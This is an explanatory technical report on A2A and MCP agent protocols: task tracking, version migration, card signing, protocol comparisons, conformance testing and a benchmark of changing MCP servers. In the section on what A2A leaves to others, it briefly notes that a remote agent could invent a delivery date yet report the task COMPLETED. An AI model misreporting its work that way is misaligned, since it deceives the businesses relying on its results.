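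The client can then follow the task in three ways. The simplest is polling, which means calling `GetTask` at intervals. This works even behind a firewall that blocks all incoming connections, but it wastes requests. If the supplier needs two hours and the purchasing agent polls every 30 seconds, it makes 240 requests to detect perhaps four changes. Polling less often saves requests, but the agent detects each change later. Polling suits simple integrations and tasks whose state rarely changes.

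With streaming, the client keeps one connection open and the remote agent sends each change as it happens. This is useful when a person is watching the screen or when a long report arrives in pieces. If the connection breaks, the client can call `SubscribeToTask`, which first returns the task's current state and then any new changes. The client may still have missed messages sent during the gap, which is one reason the specification recommends putting results in artifacts. If the task finished during the gap, `SubscribeToTask` returns an `UnsupportedOperationError`, and the client must call `GetTask` instead.

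The specification is also inconsistent about when a stream ends. One passage requires the remote agent to close the stream when the task reaches a terminal state, and another also includes interrupted states. Corti documents a live A2A 1.0 service that closes the stream in both cases. If the remote agent interrupts a task to ask about delivery dates and closes the stream, a client that expects this only at terminal states could treat it as a broken connection.

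The third method is a webhook, a web address where the client receives notifications. A2A calls these push notifications. The purchasing agent registers the address with its request, disconnects, and later receives something like this:

```http
POST /a2a/quotes HTTP/1.1
Host: buyer.example
Authorization: Bearer hook-7f31...
Content-Type: application/a2a+json

{
  "statusUpdate": {
    "taskId": "task-58",
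    "contextId": "ctx-12",
    "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED" }
  }
}
```

Webhooks suit jobs that take hours or days and clients that the remote agent can reach over the internet. This notification doesn't contain the quote, so the purchasing agent fetches it with `GetTask` unless it has already arrived in a separate artifact update. The remote agent must try to deliver each notification at least once, but it may give up after repeated failures, and notifications can arrive twice. A careful client therefore polls occasionally and ignores duplicates.

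Webhooks also carry a risk for the remote agent, because the client chooses the address. A malicious client could register an address inside the supplier's network and make the supplier's agent send requests there. The specification recommends that agents refuse private addresses, and it requires clients to check that a notification carries the right credentials.

### Three bindings and a version header

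The requests above use JSON-RPC, one of three standard bindings. A binding is a way to encode A2A's operations for a particular kind of connection. The second is gRPC, a system for remote calls that sends compact binary messages, and the third is HTTP+JSON, which uses ordinary web addresses. In HTTP+JSON, the first request for a quote becomes:

```http
POST /message:send HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/a2a+json
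Authorization: Bearer eyJhbG...
A2A-Version: 1.0

{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-1",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [{ "text": "Please quote for 200 oak chairs." }]
  }
}
```

Similarly, `GetTask` has the same name in JSON-RPC and gRPC but becomes `GET /tasks/{id}` in HTTP+JSON. If an agent offers several bindings, all of them must support the same operations and return equivalent results, so developers can choose between them on practical grounds. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, the second part of Ghumare's guide, suggests starting with HTTP+JSON because a developer can test it from a terminal. But an agent doesn't have to offer all three bindings, and one that offers only gRPC can't work with a client that supports only HTTP+JSON, even though both implement A2A.

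Errors also have to match across bindings. A missing task returns error −32001 in JSON-RPC, `NOT_FOUND` in gRPC and status 404 in HTTP+JSON. Several other A2A errors share HTTP status 400, so the body of the reply must include the error's name. The specification's rules and examples use different formats for this body, so a client may have to read both.

The `A2A-Version` header specifies which version's rules the remote agent should apply. It contains only the first two numbers of the version, such as 1.0, because later corrections to the text don't affect compatibility. If the header is missing, the agent must assume version 0.3. Clients written for 0.3 might not send the header, so this rule lets them keep working as long as the agent still supports that version. If the agent doesn't support it, it returns a `VersionNotSupportedError`.

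The rule is easy to break by accident because most of the specification's own examples use the 1.0 message format but omit the header. A request copied from one of them therefore counts as a request for version 0.3. During a migration, a supplier can list each binding in its card twice, once per version, so that clients can choose the entry they understand. Interoperability tests look for mistakes in such mixed deployments, among other things.

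### What changed between 0.3 and 1.0

Most guides from 2025 describe messages that an agent supporting only version 1.0 would reject. The main changes, according to Agentic AI Foundation and *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*, are:

| | Version 0.3 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's address | `url`, with other addresses in a separate list | Ordered list in `supportedInterfaces` |
| Protocol version in the card | One for the whole card | One for each address |
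| Method for sending a message | `message/send` | `SendMessage` |
| State of a finished task | `completed` | `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED` |
| Role of the client | `user` | `ROLE_USER` |
| Text part | `{"kind": "text", "text": "Hello"}` | `{"text": "Hello"}` |
| End of a stream | Last update contains `final: true` | Agent closes the stream |
| HTTP path for sending | `/v1/message:send` | `/message:send` |
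| Listing tasks | gRPC and HTTP+JSON only | All three bindings |

Still older guides put the card at `agent.json`, which the project renamed `agent-card.json` in July 2025.

Version 1.0 also enforces the rules for streams more strictly. A stream must contain either a single message or a task followed by updates. Under 0.3, the server software tolerated an agent that sent a message and then task updates. Under 1.0, the same agent causes an `InvalidAgentResponseError`, which Ghumare describes as the most common problem when developers migrate real agents. The error appears only when the agent runs, so a developer can update the code and start the server without any warning that the agent is broken.

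Some current documentation mixes the two versions. The examples in *Life of a Task* call `SendMessage` but give the role as `user`. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the 1.0 card fields but tells developers to implement `message/send`. *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* calls a stream event `taskStatusUpdate`, while the specification calls it `statusUpdate`. Where documents differ, the project's formal data definitions in `a2a.proto` take precedence.

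Developers' tools took months to support version 1.0. The project froze the 1.0 text on 12 March 2026, but its JavaScript toolkit reached general availability for 1.0 only on 22 July. The software company MuleSoft moved its connector from 0.3 to 1.0 on 3 August, and the connector's 2 November release still uses 1.0, according to the *A2A Connector Release Notes*. The programme of AGNTCon+MCPCon Europe (2026), where two maintainers explained the 1.0 release, describes its incompatible changes as unavoidable.

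### How a supplier signs its card

Version 1.0 also spells out how to sign an Agent Card so that clients can detect changes to it. A signature covers an exact sequence of bytes, but two programs can write the same JSON with different spacing or with the fields in a different order. The supplier's software therefore has to put the card into a standard form first:

1. It removes the `signatures` field and any fields that the rules treat as unset.
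2. It sorts the remaining fields by name, removes unnecessary spaces and writes numbers and text in a fixed way.
3. It creates a short header that names the signing method and the key. The header may also give a web address for the public key.
4. It encodes the header and the card as plain characters, joins them with a full stop and signs the result with the supplier's private key:

```text
signature = Sign(private key, base64url(header) + "." + base64url(card))
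```

The client repeats the first two steps on the card it received, obtains the public key and checks the signature. If someone has replaced the supplier's address with their own, the check fails.

The first step is the easiest to get wrong. An empty list of extensions must be removed, but an empty description stays because every card must have that field. `"streaming": false` also stays if the supplier wrote it explicitly, and software that drops it while reading the card will compute different bytes and reject a genuine signature.

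Signing a card is optional, and the specification only recommends that clients verify the signature before trusting the card. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed that exact card, but not who holds the key or whether the agent has the listed skills.

### What A2A leaves to others

The fixed path for cards helps a purchasing agent only if it already knows the supplier's domain. To find an unfamiliar supplier of oak chairs, it needs a registry, a service that collects cards and lets clients search them by skill. *Agent Discovery in A2A* describes such registries but notes that the standard defines no common way to query them. Google's Agent Registry, for example, has its own interface and requires Google permissions, according to Google Cloud's *Call an agent using its registry A2A endpoint*. A client written for one registry may need new code to search another,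 which brings back some of the integration work that A2A removes between agents. In April 2026 the Linux Foundation still listed consolidating registry work as a future task.

A2A doesn't issue credentials either. The card states that the supplier expects a bearer token, but the company has to get one by other means, perhaps by opening a customer account. So a purchasing agent could find a suitable supplier and read its card within a second, then wait days for a person to approve the account.

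Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines no field for what an agent charges for its work, whether in cards, skills, tasks or artifacts. The price of the chairs also has no dedicated field and is ordinary data inside the artifact. The supplier in the example above chose the name `unitPrice`, but another supplier might write `price` and mean the total for all 200 chairs. A separate standard, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), covers payment. According to the Linux Foundation, more than 60 organisations in payments and financial services supported AP2 by April 2026.

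A2A does not prove that the remote agent did the work. `COMPLETED` is only that agent's report, and a supplier's agent that invented a delivery date would send the same messages as one that checked. Artifacts have no signature field, and a signature on the agent's card does not cover them. Two companies could agree on an extension, an optional addition to the protocol, that attaches signatures or evidence to each artifact, but both would have to implement it. The task's history is weak evidence because the remote agent decides which messages to keep in it. A company that may later need to show what it ordered should keep its own copy of the exchange.

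## Do agents need a separate protocol for talking to each other?

Getting a quote for 200 chairs over A2A requires an Agent Card, a task with several states and an artifact. The supplier could instead offer its quoting agent as an MCP tool. Developers disagree about whether a second protocol is worth the extra work.

The Linux Foundation and *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (2025) share the usual view that MCP is for tools and data and A2A is for work between agents. According to Predoaia and colleagues, several academic papers recommend using the two together, and research systems for incident response, engineering design and digital twins do so.

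Sceptics think an agent is just another tool. A talk at the 2025 AI Engineer World's Fair was titled "MCP is all you need", and that year engineers posted on Amazon's and Microsoft's developer sites about using MCP for communication between agents. Predoaia and colleagues treat the talk and posts as signs of what practitioners are trying, not as scientific evidence. Both companies also support A2A in their clouds, so the posts don't show that either has chosen one protocol over the other.

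### A quote as a tool call

An MCP client can't see how a tool works inside, so a tool can contain a whole agent. The supplier might define one like this:

```json
{
  "name": "request_quote",
  "description": "Get a price and delivery date for office furniture",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "item": { "type": "string" },
      "quantity": { "type": "integer" },
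      "deliverBy": { "type": "string", "format": "date" }
    },
    "required": ["item", "quantity", "deliverBy"]
  }
}
```

With this definition, the purchasing agent must give a deadline before it can ask for a quote. Over A2A, it sent a sentence of free text, and the supplier's agent had to notice that the date was missing. For a predictable request, the tool is simpler and safer.

The schema only covers questions that the supplier's developer foresaw. If the purchasing agent wants to know whether a mix of oak and beech chairs would arrive sooner, it needs another tool or a free-text field, and the two sides need a way to keep track of the conversation. A2A has task and context IDs for this. An MCP server can return a quote number for the client to pass back in later calls, but each supplier's developer has to invent that convention, so it may differ between suppliers.

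Because MCP supports questions to the user and has a Tasks extension, a developer can now build most of the chair exchange on either protocol.

### One workflow, built twice

Predoaia and colleagues tested the sceptical view directly in a York study reported in July 2026. They built the same system twice, once on each protocol. The system turns a description in ordinary language into a domain model, a formal list of the things in some area and how they relate. One prompt describes a library that owns books and authors, where deleting the library deletes both. The system writes the model in Emfatic, a text format from which other software can generate Java code.

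Both versions run the same loop under a program called the collaboration agent:

```text
repeat up to N times:
    the solution agent writes a model from the prompt
    the syntactic supervisor parses it
        errors?  add them to the prompt and start again
    the semantic supervisor compares it with the description
        errors?  add them to the prompt and start again
    return the model
return failure
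```

The solution agent and the semantic supervisor use the same language model, qwen2.5-coder:32b. The other two programs don't use a language model, and many developers would not call them agents. The syntactic supervisor has to run in Java because the Emfatic parser does, while common agent frameworks mostly use Python. The loop therefore needs a protocol that works across programming languages.

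In the MCP version, each agent is a server with a single tool, and the collaboration agent calls the tools in turn. In the A2A version, the agents exchange tasks, status updates and artifacts under one task ID and one context ID. The York team ran 30 prompts, 10 simple and 20 harder, to check that both versions worked. The team did not aim to measure performance and gives no success rates or running times.

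| | MCP version | A2A version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1,255 | 1,898 |
| Kinds of coordination building block | 4 | 10 |
| Stages in one delegation | 2 | 6 |

The A2A version has 51% more code than the MCP version. Each A2A delegation involves discovering the agent, creating a task, sending the message, updating the task's state, delivering the artifact and completing the task. The MCP version only sets up a connection and calls a tool.

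Part of this difference comes from how the team used A2A. Replying without creating a task would remove several of the six stages, but the York version uses streaming and the full task lifecycle. The count also includes discovery for A2A but not for MCP, although an MCP client can list a server's tools before calling one. In MCP's favor, the protocol has since dropped its opening handshake, which probably accounts for some of the connection stage. The figures show that the richer protocol takes more code when developers use its features, but they give little indication of how much code the smallest workable A2A system needs.

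The team also judged both protocols against seven requirements. It took these requirements from earlier surveys and from the industry partners of MOSAICO, an EU-funded research project whose members include the National Bank of Greece and Collins Aerospace.

| Requirement | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Finding agents and learning what they do | Met | Met |
| Separating prose from structured data in a message | Met | Met |
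| Conversations of several turns | Not met | Met |
| Asynchronous work and live updates | Met | Met |
| Tracing a whole job across agents | Partly met | Partly met |
| Free choice of language and framework | Met | Met |
| Access control | Met | Met |

Neither protocol has an ID that links each agent's work to the overall job, so both versions rely on Langfuse, a separate monitoring tool, to trace that work.

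The two protocols differ on only one row, conversations of several turns. None of the York agents ever asked for clarification, so the team judged this row by reading the specifications. The team defines the requirement as the solution agent's ability to request clarification, and MCP servers could already ask the user questions during a call. MCP's "not met" rests on a stricter standard, that the protocol itself should track the task or conversation, and MCP had an experimental Tasks feature by November 2025. The team last consulted the specifications on 25 July 2026, three days before the MCP revision, so the row is not settled for a developer choosing today.

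Predoaia and colleagues present their results as design observations from one narrow pattern with a fixed order of steps, and make no general claim for either protocol. They also considered another MCP design, in which agents leave messages for each other in shared mailboxes or task queues, but left it for future work because the application would then have to match replies to requests and manage the conversations itself.

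A larger limit is that one team wrote all four agents, so if two of them used different conventions, the team could edit both. The supplier and the purchasing company can't edit each other's agents, and cooperation between separate organisations is the main thing A2A's supporters say it makes easier. So the study supports the sceptics for a small system under one owner, but it doesn't test cooperation between organisations, where the usual view is strongest.

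There is little evidence from production. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, Rachel Neriya Schifter describes her team's experience at Eon, a cloud data company. When three specialist agents in Eon's assistant had to move out of its main process, the team put them behind A2A instead of writing a separate contract for each. A2A did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about an answer's origin for a second person to check it. The team would still choose A2A. But these agents all belonged to one company, and the foundation that published the account hosts A2A.

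IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for online advertising, has reference agents for buying and selling ads. They use MCP as the main route and A2A for conversational queries, according to *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026). The chair example suggests the same split, with a schema for routine requests and free-form messages for the rest.

### ACP, ANP and Agora

MCP and A2A are two of many candidates. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) quotes the Forrester analyst David Mooter, who sees "a land grab" by organisations that each want their own protocol. Several protocols even share the abbreviation "ACP", which can mean IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, the Agent Client Protocol for connecting coding agents to editors, or the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 18 protocols,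 describes two more with the same abbreviation. IBM's protocol, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and Agora each differ from A2A in their own way.

Before it merged into A2A, IBM's ACP treated every agent as an ordinary web service. A developer could put a language model, a simple tool or an existing program behind the same kind of web address. Each message had a role and a list of parts labelled by content type, so it could combine text, images and audio. An agent's software package could also include its manifest, ACP's equivalent of an Agent Card, so a developer could read it without contacting a running agent. For larger jobs, an optional router agent passed messages between the others. A2A's HTTP+JSON binding now offers similar access through plain web requests.

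ANP changes how two agents that have never dealt with each other establish contact. Each agent has a decentralised identifier (DID), a name that leads to a file with the agent's public keys and addresses. In the form ANP recommends, that file sits on the owner's own website. A first contact between the two companies would go like this:

1. The purchasing agent sends a signed request that contains its identifier, for example `did:wba:buyer.example`.
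2. The supplier's agent fetches the file `did.json` from the buyer's website and reads the public key.
3. It checks the signature and issues a token that expires after a set time.
4. The purchasing agent attaches the token to its later requests.

With ANP, the purchasing agent can get a token without waiting for a customer account, because its proof of identity comes from the buyer's own website. The supplier learns only that the request came from a holder of the private key that matches the public key on that website, and still has to decide whether to sell to the company on credit. This form of identifier also depends on the domain name system, so it is only partly decentralised.

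Agora starts from the cost of having a language model read every message. Two agents begin in ordinary language. If they expect to repeat an exchange, they agree on a protocol document, a plain-text description of the fields and what each one means. For chair quotes it might read:

```text
quantity    whole number, at least 1
deliverBy   last acceptable date of arrival at the buyer's address
unitPrice   euros per chair, without tax, delivery included
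```

Each agent's model then writes a routine, a short program that handles messages of this kind. Later requests refer to the document by its hash, a fingerprint computed from its text:

```json
{
  "protocolHash": "a41f9c...",
  "protocolSources": ["https://supplier.example/protocols/quote.txt"],
  "body": { "item": "oak-chair", "quantity": 200, "deliverBy": "2027-01-15" }
}
```

If the supplier's agent recognises the hash and has a routine for it, it answers without using its model. Otherwise, its model reads the request and can fetch the document for next time. Nobody can alter the agreement unnoticed, because changing a single word produces a different hash. If a routine fails, the agents can return to ordinary language and negotiate again.

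This saves money only if the agents repeat the exchange enough times. Suppose setting up the document and routines costs *s*, an exchange that a model reads costs *m* and one that a routine handles costs *r*. The saving starts after more than *s*/(*m* − *r*) exchanges. If the setup costs as much as 30 ordinary exchanges and routines cost almost nothing, that is about 30 exchanges. A company that buys chairs once a decade is better off without the document. Researchers have also compared A2A, ACP, ANP and Agora on the same tasks.

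### Valid messages with two meanings

The finished quote in the A2A example contained `"deliveryDate": "2027-01-12"`, three days before the company's deadline. If the supplier means the day the chairs leave its warehouse, and the lorry takes five days, the chairs will arrive on 17 January, two days late. The JSON was valid and the task reached `COMPLETED`, so nothing in the exchange indicated a problem to either agent.

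Yuan and colleagues argue that this kind of failure is typical. They score protocols separately on delivery, shared structure and shared meaning. Their own example is a request to book a flight to Springfield, where a human travel agent would ask which Springfield. Most of the 18 protocols do well on delivery and structure and poorly on meaning. For the five protocols discussed so far, the scores for meaning are:

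| Protocol | Clarifying requests | Keeping shared context | Verifying plans and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| A2A | Explicit | Explicit | Partial |
| IBM's ACP | Little or none | Partial | Little or none |
| ANP | Little or none | Explicit | Explicit |
| Agora | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit |

The survey's scores come mainly from official specifications, and Yuan and colleagues call them an interpretive summary, not a benchmark. Some of A2A's scores seem too high. Yuan and colleagues write that each capability in an Agent Card has clearly defined inputs and outputs, but skills in version 1.0 lack those definitions. MCP's lowest score for clarification seems harsh, since its servers can ask questions too.

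A channel for questions also helps only if an agent notices that it needs to ask one. In this example, the ambiguous term, "delivery", is in the supplier's answer, which arrives when the task has already finished. The purchasing agent would have to notice the ambiguity and start a second task to ask what the term means.

Developers usually fill such gaps with prompts and custom code, which Yuan and colleagues regard as a hidden burden. For example, each of the supplier's customers might have to add an instruction to ask whether the date means dispatch or arrival. A2A's own supporters describe its role in different ways. In its April 2026 announcement, the Linux Foundation credited the protocol with "a common semantic model", but Luca Muscariello, an engineer at Cisco, called it "the syntactic layer" in the same announcement and said that richer semantics were still to come.

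A shared vocabulary for one trade would help more directly. Google's *Developer’s Guide to AI Agent Protocols* describes the Universal Commerce Protocol, which fixes the fields of shopping requests and replies and keeps them the same over MCP, A2A or an ordinary web interface. ANP is more general and lets an agent link terms to public definitions. The Agora document above defines `deliverBy` as a date of arrival, which settles its meaning for two agents. In each case the shared meaning comes from the definition, and the supplier could use the same definition in an MCP tool or an A2A artifact. The choice between MCP and A2A therefore matters less for shared meaning than the dispute about them might suggest.

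### Support for A2A and use of it

A2A's supporters point to its wide adoption. According to the Linux Foundation, more than 150 organisations supported the protocol by April 2026, up from about 50 a year earlier, and its main GitHub repository had more than 22,000 stars. Microsoft had built A2A into Azure AI Foundry and Copilot Studio, and Amazon had built it into Bedrock AgentCore Runtime, so three of the largest clouds, including Google's, supported it.

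Rijo gives a much lower figure in November 2026, with only 5 of 22 AI firms using A2A. The number comes from an image caption that doesn't list the firms or define "use". Google, Microsoft and Amazon might account for three of the five because their clouds can run A2A agents, or the count might include only firms whose own products call other agents. Without a list of the firms, the figure supports little more than doubt that A2A is widely used.

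The two figures can both be right, because an organisation can support a standard by lending its name, and a cloud provider can offer hosting for A2A agents even if few customers build them. The Linux Foundation also reports production use in supply chains, financial services, insurance and IT operations, but gives no count of tasks or of companies whose agents work with another company's. Such a count would measure interoperability better than the number of supporters does.

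Public Agent Cards are a more direct measure. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, from the API directory APIs.io, lists 421 providers that publish a file at A2A's standard path, with 2,667 skills between them. APIs.io rates 258 of them (61%) as conforming to version 1.0, although its summary claims that most published cards are not really A2A. A separate census found 310 public cards. These counts miss agents that work only inside a company and include agents that nobody calls.

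There is some evidence that consumer agents use MCP, but little that they use A2A. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, describes how OpenAI's Dots use the plugins and tools that a person has connected to ChatGPT. ChatGPT's Developer Mode has supported MCP since September 2025, according to *MCP vs A2A in 2026*, and 9to5Mac reports that OpenAI's new plugin format can bundle MCP servers. Dots can therefore probably reach MCP servers through plugins, but these sources don't show that a Dot can delegate work to another company's agent over A2A.

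Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the launch announcement for its personal agent, mentions neither protocol. Muse opens a browser, fills in forms and uses the apps that its user connects. Meta runs an MCP server that lets other companies' agents reach its developer services, but this doesn't show that Muse uses MCP.

Muse can also set up its own connection to a service that has a public programming interface, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent*. This weakens the economic case for any shared protocol, because connectors are cheap when agents write their own. If Muse were buying the chairs, it could fill in the order form on the supplier's website even if the supplier didn't support A2A. But a connector built for one website works only there, and it may stop working when the supplier redesigns the form.

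## How are agents and servers from different makers tested together?

Most testing starts by checking whether a single program behaves as the protocol's specification requires, which is called conformance. Each protocol has an official set of tests for this.

A2A's test set is the Technology Compatibility Kit. A developer gives the kit the address of a running agent, and the kit fetches the Agent Card and chooses tests to match what the card declares. For example, it can test streaming if the supplier's card lists it. A2A Protocol divides the tests into mandatory and optional ones and grades agents on four levels. Each requirement has an ID, such as `CORE-SEND-001`, that a developer can trace to a section of the specification, according to SkillsMP's *run-tck*, a copy of the kit's instructions.

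Some tests contain deliberate mistakes, such as malformed messages, wrong content types or methods that don't exist. A2A has no method called `GetPrice`, so a test of this kind could send:

```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 9, "method": "GetPrice", "params": {} }
```

The agent should refuse with the standard error code:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 9,
  "error": { "code": -32601, "message": "Method not found" }
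}
```

An agent that guessed what the sender wanted and returned a price would fail, even if the price was right.

MCP's conformance suite tests clients as well as servers. To test a client, it acts as the server and examines what the client sends. A copy of the suite's documentation hosted by Socket lists a scenario called `initialize`, which checks whether the client sends its protocol version, name and software version and handles the reply properly. That scenario covers the handshake that MCP dropped in July 2026, so it matters only for older versions of the protocol.

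The suite tests a server by calling tools with fixed names, such as `test_simple_text`, which the developer has to add. According to Plain's *MCP Conformance Testing*, the developers of the web framework Plain run the suite against a small server they built for this purpose. A pass shows that their software handles tool calls correctly, but not whether a real tool such as `check_stock` returns true figures.

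Published Agent Cards suggest that many developers don't run such tests, or ignore the results. API Evangelist (2026) found in July that only 10 of 65 API providers with a card passed every structural check for version 1.0.

### Grading the toolkits

Few developers write protocol messages by hand. They use a toolkit (also called an SDK), so a mistake in one toolkit can affect every program built with it. The MCP maintainers made their conformance tests available in January 2026, 14 months after the protocol's release, and now use them to sort the official toolkits into tiers. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* sets these requirements, among others:

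| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required tests passed | 100% | 80% | No minimum |
| Support for new features | Before the new specification is out | Within 6 months | No commitment |
| Fixes for critical bugs | Within 7 days | Within two weeks | No requirement |
| Stable release | Required | At least one | Not required |

The 100% excludes tests for experimental features, tests whose correctness is disputed, and tests for older versions unless the toolkit's makers say it supports them. No tier requires extensions such as MCP's Tasks extension. Two Tier 1 toolkits can therefore fail to work together on a slow job, and a Tier 1 toolkit can fail to work with a server from before July 2026.

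A tier can also hide large differences between a toolkit's server and client results. The official PHP toolkit, which is in Tier 3, passed all 67 server tests but only 10 of 50 client tests in an August 2026 audit, according to Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)*. Of the 40 client failures, 38 involve OAuth. A stock server built with this toolkit might work well, but a client built with it could have trouble logging in to other makers' servers.

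The percentages are reliable only if the tests are. To keep the suite up to date, the Model Context Protocol project now requires a test before a change to the protocol's behaviour can become final. A separate file must link each "must" and "should" in the change to a check or explain why there isn't one.

### One message through several toolkits

Two programs can each pass tests separately and still fail to work together, because the specifications leave some behaviour open. The A2A specification, for example, gives two different rules for when a stream ends. A2A Protocol's *ITK* describes the Integration Test Kit, a second kit that tests toolkits with each other.

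The kit starts several agents, each built with a different toolkit or version, and gives one of them a nested instruction. That agent carries out its part and forwards the rest to the next agent, which does the same. The kit plans a route that uses every connection exactly once in each direction. Counting each direction separately, *n* agents have *n*(*n* − 1) connections, so the four stable agents in the kit (Python and Go, each in versions 0.3 and 1.0) have 12. After the last agent replies, the kit checks the returned trace to see whether the message reached every stop.

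As of June 2026, the kit had no stable agents for TypeScript, Java, .NET or Rust. Its developers had yet to add tests for error handling, Agent Card exchange and basic methods such as `GetTask`.

A test can produce a complete trace even when some steps are faulty. In *ITK*, an issue filed with the A2A project, the contributor zeroasterisk reported that the streaming tests for version 1.0 "pass for the wrong reason". The test runner expected stream updates in the 0.3 format, but the 1.0 agents sent them in the new format. The tests still passed because they compared only the final text. An Elixir agent that zeroasterisk added could stream, but its card had to omit streaming because the other agents would have failed to handle its updates.

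### An old client meets a new agent

Suppose the purchasing agent uses A2A 0.3 and the supplier upgrades its agent to 1.0. *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports on all six pairings of two clients and three servers, using the Python toolkit:

| | 0.3 server | 1.0 server, default settings | 1.0 server, compatibility on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 client | Works | Fails | Works |
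| 1.0 client | Works | Works | Works |

The failure happens before the client has sent any message. It downloads the supplier's card and looks for the agent's address in a field called `url`. Version 1.0 moved the address into `supportedInterfaces`, so the client stops with an error. Adapted to the chair example and shortened, it reads:

```text
Failed to validate agent card structure from
https://supplier.example/.well-known/agent-card.json:
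[{"type": "missing", "loc": ["url"], "msg": "Field required"}]
```

The card is valid under version 1.0 and the client correctly rejects it under version 0.3, so each program would pass its own conformance test.

The supplier can fix this without any change on the buyer's side. Its developers add a second entry to the card for the same address:

```json
"supportedInterfaces": [
  {
    "url": "https://agents.supplier.example/rpc",
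    "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
  },
  {
    "url": "https://agents.supplier.example/rpc",
    "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
    "protocolVersion": "0.3"
  }
]
```

They also have to switch on translation of the old messages, which is off by default:

```python
routes = create_jsonrpc_routes(
    request_handler=handler,
    rpc_url="/rpc",
    enable_v0_3_compat=True,
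)
```

The toolkit then publishes a card with the fields that both versions need. Platforms that store their own copy of the card, such as Google's Gemini Enterprise, also need the new card.

Ghumare gives a different error for the same pairing, `VersionNotSupportedError`, which the server sends in reply to a message. The two accounts are compatible, because a client could send that message without reading the new card if it already had the supplier's address, perhaps from a card it saved before the upgrade.

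Mixed versions are normal because toolkits don't all change at once. The A2A project has toolkits in six languages, and the JavaScript one reached its stable 1.0 release four months after the A2A 1.0 specification. During those months, a company that used this toolkit and wanted stable software had to stay on 0.3, even if its suppliers upgraded. Ghumare advises developers to plan around the gap.

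A gateway can translate between protocol versions, but it can't add features the older version lacks. MuleSoft's gateway converts 1.0 requests for agents that support only 0.3. It rejects `ListTasks`, which has no JSON-RPC equivalent in 0.3, and every method for setting up push notifications.

MCP's last revision went more smoothly because, according to Model Context Protocol, updated Tier 1 toolkits came out with the July specification. But Tier 2 toolkits have six months to catch up, which is longer than A2A's JavaScript users had to wait.

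### When a server's tools change

A server's developer can rename a tool, add a parameter or rewrite a description even if the protocol stays the same. Most benchmarks of MCP tasks keep the tools fixed, but *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, July 2026) tests how such changes affect agents.

The researchers first measured how much real servers change. Over three months of weekly checks on 1,869 remote servers, the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. They also collected 9,273 past versions of 515 servers from NPM, a public library of JavaScript packages. Between a server's first and latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. These figures cover only servers that the team could still run.

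Old server versions often break because something they depend on has disappeared, so Liu and colleagues made new versions. They took 123 servers that need no access key, with 1,272 tools in total, and had Claude Opus 4.5 edit the code. In each round, the model applied one of 11 kinds of change drawn from the real histories. Four affect whole tools (for example, adding or removing one), four affect parameters and three affect only descriptions. They told the model to keep existing functions working and checked the result with automatic tests.

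Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks on the original servers, after three rounds of changes and after five. Another model, DeepSeek-Chat, scored how well each agent had fulfilled the task, from 1 to 10. Seven of the twelve are shown here:

| Model | Original | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
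| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.32 | −15.3% |
| GPT-4o | 5.24 | 5.03 | 4.43 | −15.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.93 | +2.3% |

Nine of the twelve models scored lower than they had on the original servers. The three that didn't had low or middling scores to begin with, and a model that already fails most tasks has little room to drop. The three best models had almost the same scores on the original servers, so a benchmark with fixed tools would not have shown the difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and the other two.

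In those three models, planning errors and reasoning errors each rose by about 35%, while badly formed calls did not increase significantly. In one task, the agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The original `get-tickets` tool accepted a city's name, and the agent got every train in one call. After the change, the parameter's description referred to another tool that could look up station codes. The agent looked them up, searched only one station in each city and missed the other trains. Its score fell from a perfect 10 to 5, although every call was valid and passing a city's name still worked.

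Agents lost 0.96 points on average when a tool was added, 0.81 when a tool's description was rewritten, and only 0.13 when a tool was removed. These estimates are rough, because when a server had changed in several ways, the team divided the loss equally among those changes. They still suggest that a supplier should retest its agent when a tool's description changes, even though many developers would treat that as a change to documentation.

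The benchmark may exaggerate how badly agents adapt to server changes. A model wrote the tasks to suit the original servers, and the team kept only those that an agent could solve there, so almost any change was likely to lower the scores. On 50 older versions of real servers, GPT-5.4 scored 12.3% lower than on the current ones and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.1% lower. The agents therefore did better on these tasks after the developers' changes than before them, although Liu and colleagues take the results as confirmation that real changes hurt agents too. In both experiments, agents did worse on versions other than the one the tasks were written for.

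Giving GPT-5.4 a memory of past workflows raised its score on the changed servers from 6.24 to 6.71, recovering about half of what it had lost. The team didn't test the memory on the original servers, where it might have helped just as much.

### Benchmarks that are themselves agents

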